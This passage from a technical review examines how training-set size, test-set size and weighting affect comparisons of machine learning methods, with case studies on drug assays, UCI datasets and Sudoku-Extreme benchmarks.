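| ResNet-101, pretrained, all weights trained | 34% | 20% | 15% |

Pretraining helped most with few images, reducing the error of the fully trained ResNet-18 by about 31 percentage points at 25 images per class and by 9 at 400. Training all the weights instead of only the final layer helped more with larger training sets, with a gain of about 2 points at 25 images per class and 14 at 400. The deepest network performed best at every size, even though it has 44.5 million weights and its smallest training sets had 2,500 images.

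In the first two rows of the table, a pretrained network with a new final layer beats one trained from random weights at 100 images per class but loses to it at 400. This does not contradict the ranking hypothesis, because a network whose weights are mostly frozen cannot keep improving with more data as a large network can. But researchers often have to choose between these two approaches, and the better choice depends on how many images they have.

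Hoiem and colleagues found another case where the learning curves of two methods of similar size crossed. Three ResNet-50 networks voting together did better than one network of twice the usual width when trained on few images, but worse at 400 images per class. A group of networks is arguably not a single architecture, so the hypothesis may not cover this case either. The result at 400 images per class is also less certain because they trained on only one sample of images at that size.

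On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, randomly cropping and flipping the training images had about the same effect as using 1.8 times as many images, at every training-set size. The choice of optimiser, the rule for updating the weights, mattered most when the training set was small and the starting weights were random. Comparing two networks with an optimiser that suits only one of them could therefore produce a ranking on small training sets that disappears on larger ones.

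### Curves that rise or bend the wrong way

Researchers usually assume that error falls as the training set grows, and that each additional example helps less than the one before. Yan and colleagues call such learning curves well-behaved. To see how common exceptions are, they examined the curves of 24 classification methods, including the multilayer perceptron, on the 265 tabular datasets in their database, with 25 training runs at each training-set size.

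They tested for two kinds of exception. A curve is non-monotone if error is significantly higher at some training-set size than at a smaller one. It is non-convex if error at some size is significantly above the straight line between a smaller and a larger size. Suppose error is 40% at 100 examples, 39% at 200 and 20% at 400. The straight line from 100 to 400 passes through 33.3% at 200, so the curve is 5.7 points above the line there. Error never rises, but the second hundred examples reduce it by only 1 point, while the next two hundred reduce it by 19.

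About 14% of all curves failed at least one test. The creators of LCDB 1.0, an earlier version of the database, had concluded that the large majority of curves are well-behaved. Yan and colleagues call that premature, because the earlier analysis compared only neighbouring training-set sizes and did not count how many violations were significant. However, the 86% of curves that passed are still a large majority, and up to 5% of curves could fail by chance. The stronger finding is that failures are concentrated in particular methods. When the inputs were not rescaled, the failure rate was 1.5% for decision trees, 27.9% for the multilayer perceptron and 58.1% for one type of support-vector machine.

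The exceptions take three main forms:

- **Peaking:** error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that is not a neural network, tends to peak when the number of training examples is about equal to the number of input variables.
- **Dipping:** error reaches a minimum, then rises and does not recover. Because a real dataset ends somewhere, an apparent dip may be the first half of a peak.
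- **Phase transitions:** error drops abruptly after changing little. Yan and colleagues picked out examples by eye, all from multilayer perceptrons.

Most of the peaks for the multilayer perceptron occurred at the same few training-set sizes on many datasets. Yan and colleagues traced them to the way the software divides examples into batches, rather than to the amount of data. If the batch size is 200 and there are 401 training examples, the last batch contains a single example, and an update based on one example can disturb the weights.

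Rescaling the inputs also changed the results. Standardising shifts and stretches each input variable so that it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which makes networks easier to train. The table shows how many curves for the multilayer perceptron failed at least one test:

| Inputs | All 265 datasets | 72 curated datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Not rescaled | 27.9% | 29.2% |
| Rescaled to a fixed range | 26.8% | 19.4% |
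| Standardised | 16.6% | 6.9% |

The 72 curated datasets exclude tasks that were too easy. On these, standardising eliminated most of the strange curves, including all the peaks and phase transitions. It helped less on the other 193 of the 265 datasets, where the figures imply a failure rate of about 20% even after standardising. Poor data preparation therefore explains many of the strange curves, but not all of them.

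### Crossing curves and model selection

Two well-behaved learning curves can still cross. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Logistic regression, the simpler method, did better with few examples, while the trees did better with many. In another comparison, the curves for logistic regression and an even simpler method crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. None of these methods is a neural network, and Viering and Loog say that deep networks may be an exception, for reasons not yet understood.

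When learning curves cross, comparing methods on small training sets to save time can lead to a poor choice. Successive halving, a common way to choose a method, trains all the candidates on a small training set, drops the worst, and continues with the others on a larger one. Yan and colleagues tried it on two groups of five methods, one whose curves rarely cross and one whose curves often do. In the first group, it almost always found the best or second-best method. In the second, starting from 16 examples, it missed both in about 80% of cases, compared with 60% for picking one of the five at random. Starting from 59 examples reduced the problem.

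### Whether the two results conflict

The hypothesis of Bornschein and colleagues concerns the order of two curves, while the tests of Yan and colleagues concern the shape of one. If two networks peak at the same size, for example, both curves are ill-behaved but the ranking never changes. Some of the curves in Bornschein and colleagues' own experiments might even count as ill-behaved, because a network that stays close to guessing at first and then improves quickly has a non-convex curve. The studies also differ in almost every other respect:

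| | Bornschein and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Four image collections | 265 tabular datasets |
| Networks | Large enough that doubling their size did not help | Default multilayer perceptron |
| Settings | Learning rate chosen at every size | Default settings at every size |
| Images or rows for measuring error | 10,000 to 50,000 | About 9% of the dataset, at most 5,000 |
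| Evidence required | Curves that cross outside bands of one standard deviation | Significant violation, after correction for many comparisons |

Tuning may account for much of the difference. Yan and colleagues' multilayer perceptron improved greatly with standardised inputs, which suggests that training problems caused many of its odd curves. They did not test whether the exceptions would survive tuning, because their experiments had already taken 600,000 hours of processor time. The size of the evaluation sets also matters. A dataset of 1,000 rows leaves only 90 for measuring error. Repeating the experiment 25 times reduces the noise, but every repetition draws on the same 1,000 rows. Bornschein and colleagues' results were far less noisy, but they used a lenient criterion and studied only images. Neither study refutes the other, and a direct test of the hypothesis needs deep networks,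 repeated training and a large test set.

### Newer tests of the hypothesis

The closest to such a test is the experiment in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* in which two medical image networks changed places as the training set grew. The task was to spot cancer in photographs of tissue, and the networks were DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2. The averages come from 1,000 copies of each network at every size, 20 for each of 50 random samples, and from a very large test set:

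| Training images | DenseNet121's lead in accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 240 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 400 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| 640 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The leads at 24 and 240 images are both far too large to be chance, so the learning curves of these deep networks really do cross. It is less clear whether this refutes the hypothesis, which applies only to well-tuned networks already so large that making them larger would not help. The study was not designed to meet these conditions. A fourth network trained with the same settings hardly learned anything, so those settings did not suit every design. Not meeting the conditions matters less in practice, because many published comparisons don't meet them either.

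A third network, a wide ResNet, was worse than both at every size, by 1.8 to 6.7 points. In this experiment, only the small differences between networks reversed as the size changed.

Small test sets would have hidden these results. With 240 training images and 60 test images, MobileNetV2 scored higher than DenseNet121 on a single split in only 46% of the samples. Averaging over 20 splits of the same 300 images raised this to 82%. If different networks win at two training-set sizes, with 60 test images at each, those results can't show whether the learning curves cross or the change is due to chance.

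The same work shows that a ranking can also depend on whether models are judged by their average accuracy or by how often each one wins. It compared two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned to predict the star ratings of reviews and tested on 600,000 reviews. With 1,000 training examples, BERT was 2.9 points more accurate on average. With 3,000, BERT still led by 0.6 points on average, but XLM-RoBERTa won most of the individual comparisons. XLM-RoBERTa's average was lower because it failed to learn in a few runs. The ranking hypothesis is about averages, but someone who can detect and repeat a failed run might prefer the model that usually wins.

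Evidence from tabular data is mixed. Before running the experiments, Shrivastava predicted that the ranking of three deep generators of artificial data would be unstable below 5,000 training rows, but it was fairly stable. The average rank correlation between 200 and 500 rows was 0.917, meaning that one pair of methods changed places on one of eight datasets. Between 10,000 and 20,000 rows it was 0.667, or one swap on each of two of the four datasets that were large enough. Shrivastava suggests that the methods keep their order at small sizes because they all perform badly, and that their differences show only when they have enough data.

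Comparing neighbouring sizes can miss a lasting change in ranking. On one dataset from a bank, the data generator TVAE did better than another, TabDDPM, at 200 and 500 rows, but worse at all five larger sizes. TVAE's lead at the two smaller sizes was within the variation between seeds, so it may not have been real. In 81% of Shrivastava's comparisons, the gap between the two best methods was smaller than that variation. These methods also generate data rather than classify it.

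*ScoringBench* (2026) ranked 51 models for tabular data on datasets cut to 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 8,000 rows, and found similar rankings at all four sizes. This range is narrow, and the correlation between two rankings of 51 models can be high even if the top few change places. The row limits also applied to training and test data combined, so the sizes of both sets changed at once.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) also supports the condition about tuning, but it varies model size instead of the number of examples. It examines whether small models can show which dataset is best for training a large one. It proves, for a simplified type of network, that very low learning rates make the small models' ranking of datasets agree with that of well-tuned large models. At higher rates, the two rankings can differ.

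### What a comparison at one size can show

A comparison at one training-set size can show which method is better at that size, given enough test examples and training runs. Whether the result holds at other sizes depends on the methods. Among similar large networks with well-chosen settings, a wide gap will probably persist, as it did on ImageNet and for the wide ResNet. A gap of a point or less may reverse when the training set triples, as it did for DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2. When the methods differ in kind, such as a frozen network and a fully trained one, or logistic regression and decision trees, even a wide gap is not reliable evidence of which method will be better at another size.

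Results at a single training-set size also cannot show how much either method would gain from more data. Hoiem and colleagues suggest that four networks may be enough for a standard evaluation, trained on all the available examples, half of them, a quarter and an eighth. If training time is proportional to the number of examples, this takes less than twice as long as training once on all of them. They recommend more runs when methods perform similarly. On a test set of 100 examples, the differences between the four scores would be mostly noise, so the extra training is useful only if the test set is large enough to measure how performance changes with training-set size.

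## Comparisons across test sets of unequal size

Researchers often test methods on many datasets and combine the scores into one average or ranking. If the test sets differ in size, a score from a few dozen examples can count as much as one from thousands. Suppose a network has a true accuracy of 80% on two tasks, one with 20 test examples and the other with 2,000. The standard errors of its two scores are 8.9 and 0.9 percentage points. The standard error of their plain average is

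½ × √(8.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 4.5 points

The pooled score, the share of all 2,020 examples that the network gets right, has a standard error of only 0.9 points. The plain average would still have a standard error of 4.5 points if the larger test set were made a hundred times larger, while adding 80 examples to the smaller one would reduce that error to 2.0 points.

However, the two averages answer different questions. If the network's accuracy is 60% on the small task and 80% on the large one, the plain average is 70% and the pooled score is 79.8%. The plain average is the expected accuracy for someone who is equally likely to face either task. The pooled score is the expected accuracy for someone who gets a hundred examples of the second task for every example of the first. If the tasks come from two clinics that treat equally many patients, the plain average is the right target, and 20 patients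 are too few to measure it well. More generally, a researcher can give each task a weight *w* that reflects how often the task will occur in use. If the weights add up to 1, the variance of the weighted average is

sum of *w*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* over all tasks

A task therefore adds the most noise when it has a large weight and few test examples.

### Deep learning on 1,310 drug assays

An assay is a laboratory test of what a chemical compound does, such as whether it blocks a certain protein. *Large-scale comparison of machine learning methods for drug target prediction on ChEMBL* (Mayr, Klambauer and colleagues, 2018) compares several kinds of deep network and several older methods, all trained to predict the results of 1,310 assays using about 456,000 compounds. Published descriptions give a range of about 100 to over 30,000 compounds per assay, but one assay has only 45 and another has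 almost 64,000.

Chemists often make many variants of one molecule, so a random split would put near-copies of the training compounds into the test set. To prevent this, the researchers kept similar compounds together when they divided the data into three folds. Scores were 0.02 lower on average than with random splits, which suggests the precaution mattered. Grouping the compounds also made the folds unequal in size and in their proportions of active and inactive compounds.

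Mayr and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen active compound above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They averaged the three AUCs for each assay and compared methods across assays with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. When they described molecules by a standard code called ECFP6, ordinary feed-forward networks had an average AUC of 0.724 and support vector machines 0.715. The test gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷, so a lead this consistent would be extremely unlikely if the two methods were equally good. They concluded that deep learning significantly outperforms all competing methods.

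Robinson, Glen and Lee (2020), in *Validating the validation*, reanalysed the ECFP6 results. They contrasted two assays:

| Assay and fold | Active compounds tested | Inactive compounds tested | Network's AUC | Support vector machine's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fold 1 | 32 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| A, fold 2 | 29 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| A, fold 3 | 29 | 6 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| B, fold 1 | 5,553 | 13,855 | 0.889 | 0.926 |
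| B, fold 2 | 6,918 | 18,247 | 0.905 | 0.926 |
| B, fold 3 | 5,491 | 13,872 | 0.906 | 0.934 |

The support vector machine has a higher average AUC than the network, by 0.10 on assay A (0.67 to 0.57) and by 0.029 on assay B (0.929 to 0.900). But its lead on A depends on a single compound. Fold 2 has only one inactive compound, so the AUC there is the share of the 29 active compounds that a model ranks above it. The support vector machine ranked 28 above it and the network ranked 18. Without this fold, the averages on assay A would be 0.53 for the support vector machine and 0.54 for the network. On B, the support vector machine has the higher AUC in every fold, and the 95% interval for each AUC extends only about 0.005 to either side.

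Robinson and colleagues express the contrast as an effect size, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical standard deviation between folds. The effect size is 0.55 for assay A and 4.40 for assay B. Both numbers are rough because there are only three folds, but the difference between them is large.

An even smaller fold in another assay contained two active compounds and one inactive one. The AUC on this fold can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a model that guesses gets each a third of the time. The network scored 0 on this fold, and 0.69 and 0.56 on the other two, which held 42 of the assay's 45 compounds. Its average for the assay was therefore 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though it did better than guessing on both of the other folds.

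### How a rank test weighs noisy differences

The Wilcoxon test takes the difference between two methods on each dataset and ranks the differences by size, ignoring which method won. The smallest difference gets rank 1 and the largest of *N* gets rank *N*. The test then adds up the ranks, counting them as positive where one method won and negative where the other did:

*W* = sum of (sign of the difference × rank of its size)

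If the methods are equally good, *W* should be close to zero. The formula does not include the number of test examples, so the 0.10 gap on assay A gets a higher rank than the 0.029 gap on assay B.

Robinson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary collection in which one task is to predict coin tosses. On ten tosses, one method gets six right and the other four, a gap of 20 points that ranks 20th, counting up from the smallest gap. On 10,000 images, the other method leads by about 5 points. This gap ranks only 7th, although it is the only one of the two that is evidence of a difference between the methods. In real collections, the smallest test sets tend to produce the largest gaps. If chance alone typically creates gaps of 0.10 on small assays, a precisely measured gap of 0.03 outranks only about a quarter of them.

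This makes the test a poor measure of the strength of evidence on each assay, but it does not explain the small p-value. Chance favours each method equally often, so the large positive and large negative ranks from noisy assays tend to cancel. Noise of this kind makes a real difference harder to detect and rarely produces a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The test's assumption that assays are independent is a more serious problem. Mayr and colleagues show that many compounds appear in several assays and that some assays are strongly correlated, so the 1,310 assays provide less evidence than 1,310 independent ones would.

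### Counting wins

Robinson and colleagues prefer the sign test, which counts only how often each method wins. They calculate that the network beats the support vector machine on 50% to 56% of assays (95% interval). The result is barely significant, and a modest correlation between assays would make it non-significant. They conclude that someone who tried only the network would miss the better method almost half the time. Among all the methods compared, the network and the support vector machine were each best on 24.6% of the test folds.

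That conclusion is probably too pessimistic, because noise pulls the share of wins towards 50%. Suppose one method is truly two percentage points more accurate on every task, and the two methods disagree on a fifth of the examples. The better method then wins about 98% of comparisons on test sets of 2,000 examples, but only about 60% of untied comparisons on test sets of 20. A win rate of 53% could therefore mean that each method is better on about half of the assays, or that the network is slightly better on most of them but the test sets are too small to show it. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation is noise.

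The large assays help distinguish these explanations. On assays with more than 1,000 test compounds, the support vector machine won 62.5% of the time. If this refers to the 177 assays whose test folds average more than 1,000 compounds, the 95% interval is about 55% to 69%, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. In that case, the network must have won about 56% of the smaller assays to win about 53% overall. The better method therefore seems to depend on assay size.

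Test-set noise cannot explain that reversal, because it does not favour either method. One possible cause is multitask learning, in which a network learns many assays at once. Mayr and colleagues expect this to help most on assays with few measurements, where the network can use what it learned from other assays. Another possible cause, raised by Robinson and colleagues, is that the networks' settings did not suit large assays.

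The reanalysis also covers only one way of describing molecules. With another set of descriptors, the original study's networks averaged 0.743 and its support vector machines 0.704, a lead more than four times as large as with ECFP6. When each method uses its best descriptors, the network still leads by 0.021. The evidence supports a small average advantage for networks on this collection, but does not show that they are the better choice for any given assay.

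*Industry-scale application and evaluation of deep learning for drug target prediction* (Sturm, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) applied models trained on public data to pharmaceutical companies' internal datasets. Deep learning again outperformed comparable models. The team included several of the original researchers, but the data were new and came from another source, so this result is stronger evidence for deep learning than another significance test on the same 1,310 assays would be. However, an average over company datasets also depends on how much weight the small ones get.

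### The UCI datasets

Much of the evidence on neural networks and small tabular datasets comes from one collection. *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014) compared 179 classifiers on 121 datasets, nearly all from the UCI repository. The smallest dataset, on types of train, has 10 examples, and the largest, from particle physics, has 130,064. The researchers expected the tiny datasets to be easy and included them to check that every classifier could learn them. They ranked the classifiers on each dataset, averaged the ranks, and concluded that random forests were the best family. Olson, Wyner and Berk later used 116 of these datasets to compare random forests with deep networks.

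Every dataset counts equally in such an average. If a classifier has an accuracy of 80% on each dataset and every listed example is used once for testing, the average over all 121 has a standard error of about 0.25 points. Averaging over many datasets reduces the noise considerably, but about 40% of the remaining variance comes from four datasets with 10, 16, 24 and 32 examples. The remaining noise matters because the best classifiers differ by so little.

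Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, found several errors in the study. For most datasets, the original researchers had chosen each classifier's settings by its accuracy on half of the examples, then reused those examples in the final test. They had also averaged each classifier's accuracy over only the datasets on which it had run successfully, so the averages covered different datasets. Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the averages for the top eight classifiers using only the datasets that all eight had completed, and the results ranged from 80.8% to 81.8%. A method that the original study had counted as a neural network scored highest, but it led the best random forest by only 0.06 percentage points.

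The original study's tests found no significant difference between the top-ranked random forest and the best support vector machine. The forest won on 56 datasets and lost on 55. After correcting the published figures, Wainberg and colleagues calculated an average lead of 0.007 percentage points. Two versions of the same random forest, which differed mainly in how they chose one setting, were 0.46 points apart in the corrected averages.

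The test folds were also faulty. The dataset with 10 examples had four test folds of two examples each, but examples 4 and 9 appeared in three folds each, examples 2 and 7 in one each, and the other six in none. If a classifier's prediction for example 4 changes in all three folds, its accuracy on the dataset changes by 37.5 points, and its average over 121 datasets by 0.3 points.

### Later comparisons on the same collection

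Klambauer, Unterthiner and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Normalizing Neural Networks*, used the 121 datasets to test a new kind of deep network against six others. They avoided the tuning error by removing the validation examples before the final test. The new network had the best average rank, and the test across datasets found its lead over each of the other six significant. The scores on the second-smallest and the largest dataset show how unequal the individual comparisons were:

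| Network | "Balloons" (16 examples) | "Miniboone" (130,064 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalizing | 100% | 93.1% |
| Plain | 50% | 92.5% |
| Highway | 25% | 92.7% |
| Residual | 100% | 92.5% |
| Batch normalization | 100% | 92.6% |
| Weight normalization | 0% | 92.7% |
| Layer normalization | 75% | 93.1% |

The scores on "balloons" move in steps of 25 points, which suggests a test set of only four examples. A network with a true accuracy of 75% would get all four right 32% of the time and two or fewer right 26% of the time. Each of the two datasets still contributes one set of ranks to the average.

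Strange scores can also come from errors in preparing the data, which a larger test set would not fix. On a dataset about the treatment of steel, the seven networks scored between 12% and 76%, although always giving the most common answer in the training data should be right about three quarters of the time. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019) reports an apparent error in how the collection was prepared. In datasets that came with a separate test set, training and test examples were encoded differently. The steel dataset is one of these, so the error may explain its scores.

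Klambauer and colleagues also compared their self-normalizing network with 17 methods of other kinds, reporting results separately for 75 datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples and 46 larger ones. Support vector machines ranked first on the small datasets, and the self-normalizing network ranked first on the large ones. The order on the large datasets is uncertain, however, because the network's lead over support vector machines was not significant (p = 0.58).

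Arora and colleagues tested the neural tangent kernel, a method that imitates an infinitely wide neural network, on 90 of the datasets, none with more than 5,000 examples. The kernel averaged 81.95%, against 81.56% for random forests. It did better on 42 datasets and worse on 40, a difference that was not significant in a sign test, but the researchers report that its advantage was significant in the Wilcoxon test. They also give a mean difference of 2.51%, which cannot be the kernel's average lead because the two averages differ by only 0.39 points.

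A lead of 0.39 points is smaller than the gap between the two versions of random forest in the corrected results of Wainberg and colleagues. Arora and colleagues took the random forest's scores from the 2014 study, including its score on the dataset with 10 examples. A different answer on example 4 in that dataset could change the forest's average over 90 datasets by up to 0.42 points. They also kept the 2014 method of choosing settings, which reused test examples. There were 105 possible combinations of settings for the kernel and four for one of the leading random forests, so reusing test examples could have raised the kernel's scores more.

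Arora and colleagues cite five datasets as evidence that the kernel is strong on small data. On each, it beat a support vector machine with a standard (Gaussian) kernel by at least 11 percentage points. All five datasets have fewer than 200 examples, and two have only 10 and 16. But on 16 examples, an 11-point lead amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers.

Their experiment on photographs is much more convincing. They trained a version of the kernel for images and a standard network, ResNet-34, on 10 to 1,280 images from CIFAR-10, with 20 random training sets at each size, and tested both on all 10,000 test images. With 320 training images, the kernel's accuracy was 36.6% and the network's was 33.2%, a gap about ten times its standard error across training sets. With 1,280 images, the network was ahead by 0.3 points, which is within the noise. The network's default settings may have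 lowered its accuracy, but the researchers reported its best test accuracy at any point in training, which favoured it.

### Rare classes

The same problem can occur inside a single test set. Scores that average over classes, such as balanced accuracy, treat each class like a separate dataset with equal weight. Suppose a test set contains 480 healthy people and 20 patients, and a network recognises 80% of each. Its ordinary accuracy has a standard error of 1.8 points. Its balanced accuracy has a standard error of

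½ × √(0.16/480 + 0.16/20) ≈ 4.6 points

The 20 patients account for 96% of this variance. Testing 80 more healthy people would leave the error at 4.6 points, while testing 80 more patients would reduce it to 2.2.

The precision of an AUC estimate also depends heavily on the number of examples in the rarer class, because AUC is calculated from pairs containing one example of each class. With a true AUC of 0.7 and 100 compounds, a common approximation gives a standard error of about 0.05 if half of the compounds are inactive and 0.10 if only five are. In the drug-discovery collection, 165 of the 1,310 assays had at least one test fold in which 90% or more of the compounds were active. Robinson and colleagues point out that real drug searches usually have the opposite imbalance, with few active compounds among many inactive ones.

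Adding rare examples to a test set reduces the random error in class-averaged scores, but it can distort other scores, such as precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Robinson and colleagues simulated a classifier on 100 active and 10,000 inactive compounds. Its outputs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and averaged 0.6 for active compounds and 0.4 for inactive ones. If it selects every compound with an output above 0.6, it should find half of the active compounds (50) and 2.3% of the inactive ones (about 230), a precision of only 18%. On a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive compounds, the same classifier would have a precision of 96%. Its expected AUC is 0.92 in both cases. A researcher who adds examples of a rare class therefore has to adjust precision and ordinary accuracy to the class proportions expected in use.

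### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to publish an interval for each dataset, along with the number of test examples in each class. Readers can then see which datasets cannot distinguish the methods, but this does not combine the results into an overall answer. The intervals also have to be calculated correctly. In a simulation with 300 examples and three folds, Robinson and colleagues found that 95% intervals based on the spread between folds contained the true AUC only 79.7% of the time.

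To combine results across datasets, researchers can weight each difference between two methods by its precision, 1/SE², where SE is its standard error. This gives the combined estimate the lowest variance if the true difference is the same on every dataset. If the differences on two datasets have standard errors of 8.9 and 0.9 points, the larger test gets about 99% of the weight, so the combined estimate is precise but reflects almost nothing about the smaller task. Weights estimated from very small tests can also be badly wrong. If both methods get all four examples in a test right, the estimated standard error is zero and the weight is infinite.

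A hierarchical model allows the true difference to vary between datasets. It treats each observed difference as the sum of a true difference and test-set noise, and assumes that the true differences have a standard deviation of τ. The weight of each dataset in the overall average is then proportional to

1 / (τ² + SE²)

With the same two standard errors, the weights depend on τ as follows:

| True variation between datasets (τ) | Weight of the smaller test | Weight of the larger test |
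|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1% | 99% |
| 3 points | 10% | 90% |
| 10 points | 36% | 64% |
| Very large | 50% | 50% |

Precision weighting and the plain average are therefore the two extremes of the same formula. The model also improves the estimate for each dataset by moving noisy results towards the average. If τ is 3 points and the average difference is 1 point, an observed difference of 10 points on the smaller test becomes an estimate of about 1.9 points.

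The main drawback is that researchers have to estimate τ, which takes many datasets, and model how the true differences vary. In the simplest model, these differences are unrelated to dataset size. The drug-discovery results suggest otherwise, since support vector machines did better on large assays and networks did better on small ones. Researchers can add dataset size to the model, or report small and large datasets separately, as Klambauer and colleagues did. Separate reporting is easier to understand, but each group contains fewer datasets and the boundary between the groups is arbitrary.

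Researchers can also set a minimum test size. Requiring an average of 1,000 test compounds per fold would keep only 177 of the 1,310 drug assays. Most of the excluded assays also have few training examples, so the remaining results would provide little evidence about learning from small data. In the UCI collection, requiring at least 1,000 examples in total would keep 46 of the 121 datasets.

*ScoringBench* (2026) cut every dataset to the same number of rows, which makes the test sets more equal in size but discards labelled test examples. For studies of small training sets, it is better to limit only the training and validation data and keep the test set large. Datasets that were small from the start cannot supply a large test set, but researchers can still report results on them, with their wider intervals, to check whether the findings also hold there.

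## Current benchmarks with small training sets

In Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of very hard 9×9 Sudoku puzzles, researchers usually train networks on 1,000 puzzles and test them on 422,786. The test set can be this large because a computer program can solve any Sudoku, which makes correct answers easy to generate. Researchers also test the same networks on 1,000 mazes, 393 other logic puzzles, and a set of just 61 puzzles. A gap of seven percentage points between two methods would far exceed test-set noise on Sudoku-Extreme, but on the smallest set it is a difference of about four puzzles.

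### Scores on Sudoku-Extreme

Wang and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2025 together with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which solved 55.0% of the test puzzles. A puzzle counts as solved only if all 81 cells are right. Later that year, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reached 87.4% with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a two-layer network that runs many times on each puzzle and revises its own answer. The standard error of that score is

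√( 0.874 × 0.126 / 422,786 ) ≈ 0.05 points

and the 95% margin is 0.1 points. Even if many test puzzles were so alike that the effective test size was only a tenth of the total, the standard error would be 0.16 points.

Scores rose further in 2026. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) raised the score to 98.75% by having a trained TRM make many randomly varied attempts at each puzzle and selecting one. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* (Drozdova, Sirbu and colleagues, 2026) reached 99.90% with a network that repeatedly removes noise from a partly filled grid. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) simplified TRM into a network called STRM, which stores all its intermediate results as running averages, some updated quickly and others slowly. STRM averaged 92.1% over two training runs. The brain-inspired system in *The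 Lagrangian Brain* (He and Wu, 2026) scored highest, solving every test puzzle, 99.99% of them within its computing budget.

| Method | Training puzzles | Test puzzles solved | Attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (2025) | 1,000 | 55.0% | 1 |
| TRM (2025) | 1,000 | 87.4% | 1 |
| Probabilistic TRM (2026) | 1,000 | 98.75% | 100 |
| Drozdova and colleagues (2026) | About 3.83 million | 99.90% | 1 |
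| STRM (2026) | 1,000 | 92.1% | 1 |
| He and Wu (2026) | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

Test-set noise cannot explain any of the differences in this table, but many of them do not measure how well a method learns from 1,000 puzzles. Drozdova and colleagues describe a training split of about 3.83 million puzzles and mention no reduction to 1,000. The number of attempts also affects the score. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) lists the probabilistic TRM at 87.3% with one attempt per puzzle and 98.8% with 100.

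Glass and colleagues showed how much these conditions matter by retraining three other networks on the usual 1,000 puzzles with a common computing budget:

| Network | Score its developers reported | Conditions | Best checkpoint after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPRM | 94.2% | 1,000 puzzles, about 100 times the computing per test puzzle | 71.1% |
| SFPRM | 96.6% | 5,000 puzzles | 73.6% |
| RSM | 97.5% | 3.8 million puzzles, extra computing per test puzzle | 20.5% |

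### What 1,000 puzzles contain

Most of the networks also receive more than the figure of 1,000 suggests. Swapping two digits throughout a Sudoku, exchanging rows within a band of three, or flipping the grid along its diagonal gives another valid puzzle. Together, such changes give 9! × 2 × 6⁸, or about 1.2 trillion, transformations. Glass and colleagues train on 1,000 transformed copies of each puzzle. The copies are mathematically equivalent to the originals, but the network learns from them what people already knew about which changes do not matter.

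Without the symmetries of Sudoku to supply extra training boards, a network may learn almost nothing general. According to the model card *sudoku dit extreme 1k*, a small network trained on the 1,000 original boards memorised them and produced valid solutions to only 0.1% of test puzzles. The benchmark therefore measures learning from 1,000 examples plus these symmetries. Many medical and industrial problems have no known set of comparable exact symmetries.

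He and Wu's system has a different advantage. It is built on the assumption that knowledge consists largely of forbidden combinations, which it learns by comparing its output with the training puzzles. The basic rules of Sudoku have exactly this form, since two cells that share a row, column or box may not contain the same digit. With 810 such pairs and nine digits, there are 7,290 prohibitions. In an experiment with 1,000 solved grids, the system learned 98.6% of these prohibitions.

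A thousand grids are plenty for inferring which pairs of digits Sudoku forbids. Two cells in the same row can hold 72 permitted ordered pairs, so each pair appears in about 14 of 1,000 grids on average. A pair that never appears is almost certainly against the rules. The perfect test score is strong evidence that the system has learned Sudoku, since a true failure rate above 0.0007% would probably have produced at least one failure. It is weaker evidence about learning from 1,000 examples in general, because few tasks consist of such simple prohibitions.

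### Two training runs and 422,786 test puzzles

With so many test puzzles, training variation becomes the main uncertainty. Glass and colleagues trained TRM and STRM with two seeds each and tested them on the full set, using both the best checkpoint (the saved version of the network that scored highest during training) and the final weights:

| Network | Best checkpoint, two seeds | Final weights, two seeds |
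|---|---|---|
| TRM | 88.4% and 88.1% | 70.0% and 84.6% |
| STRM | 91.3% and 93.0% | 90.3% and 92.1% |

The two final STRM scores imply a standard deviation between runs of about 1.3 points, roughly 30 times the test-set noise. For TRM, the standard deviation is 10 points. In Jordan's long training runs on CIFAR-10, by contrast, test-set noise accounted for nearly all the spread between seeds.

A standard deviation estimated from only two runs has a 95% interval from about half to 32 times the estimate. STRM leads TRM by an average of 13.9 points with final weights, but a t-test on the four scores gives a p-value of about 0.2 because the two TRM runs differ so much. The 3.8-point lead at the best checkpoints is better supported. It just reaches significance at the 5% level if both methods are assumed to vary equally between runs, but not if their variation may differ.

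Results from other runs also support that smaller lead. With a higher learning rate, TRM's best checkpoints scored 87.9% and 87.1%. TRM's original score was 87.4%, and another team's rerun peaked at 86.65%. All six TRM results are therefore below both STRM results, although the training recipes differed.

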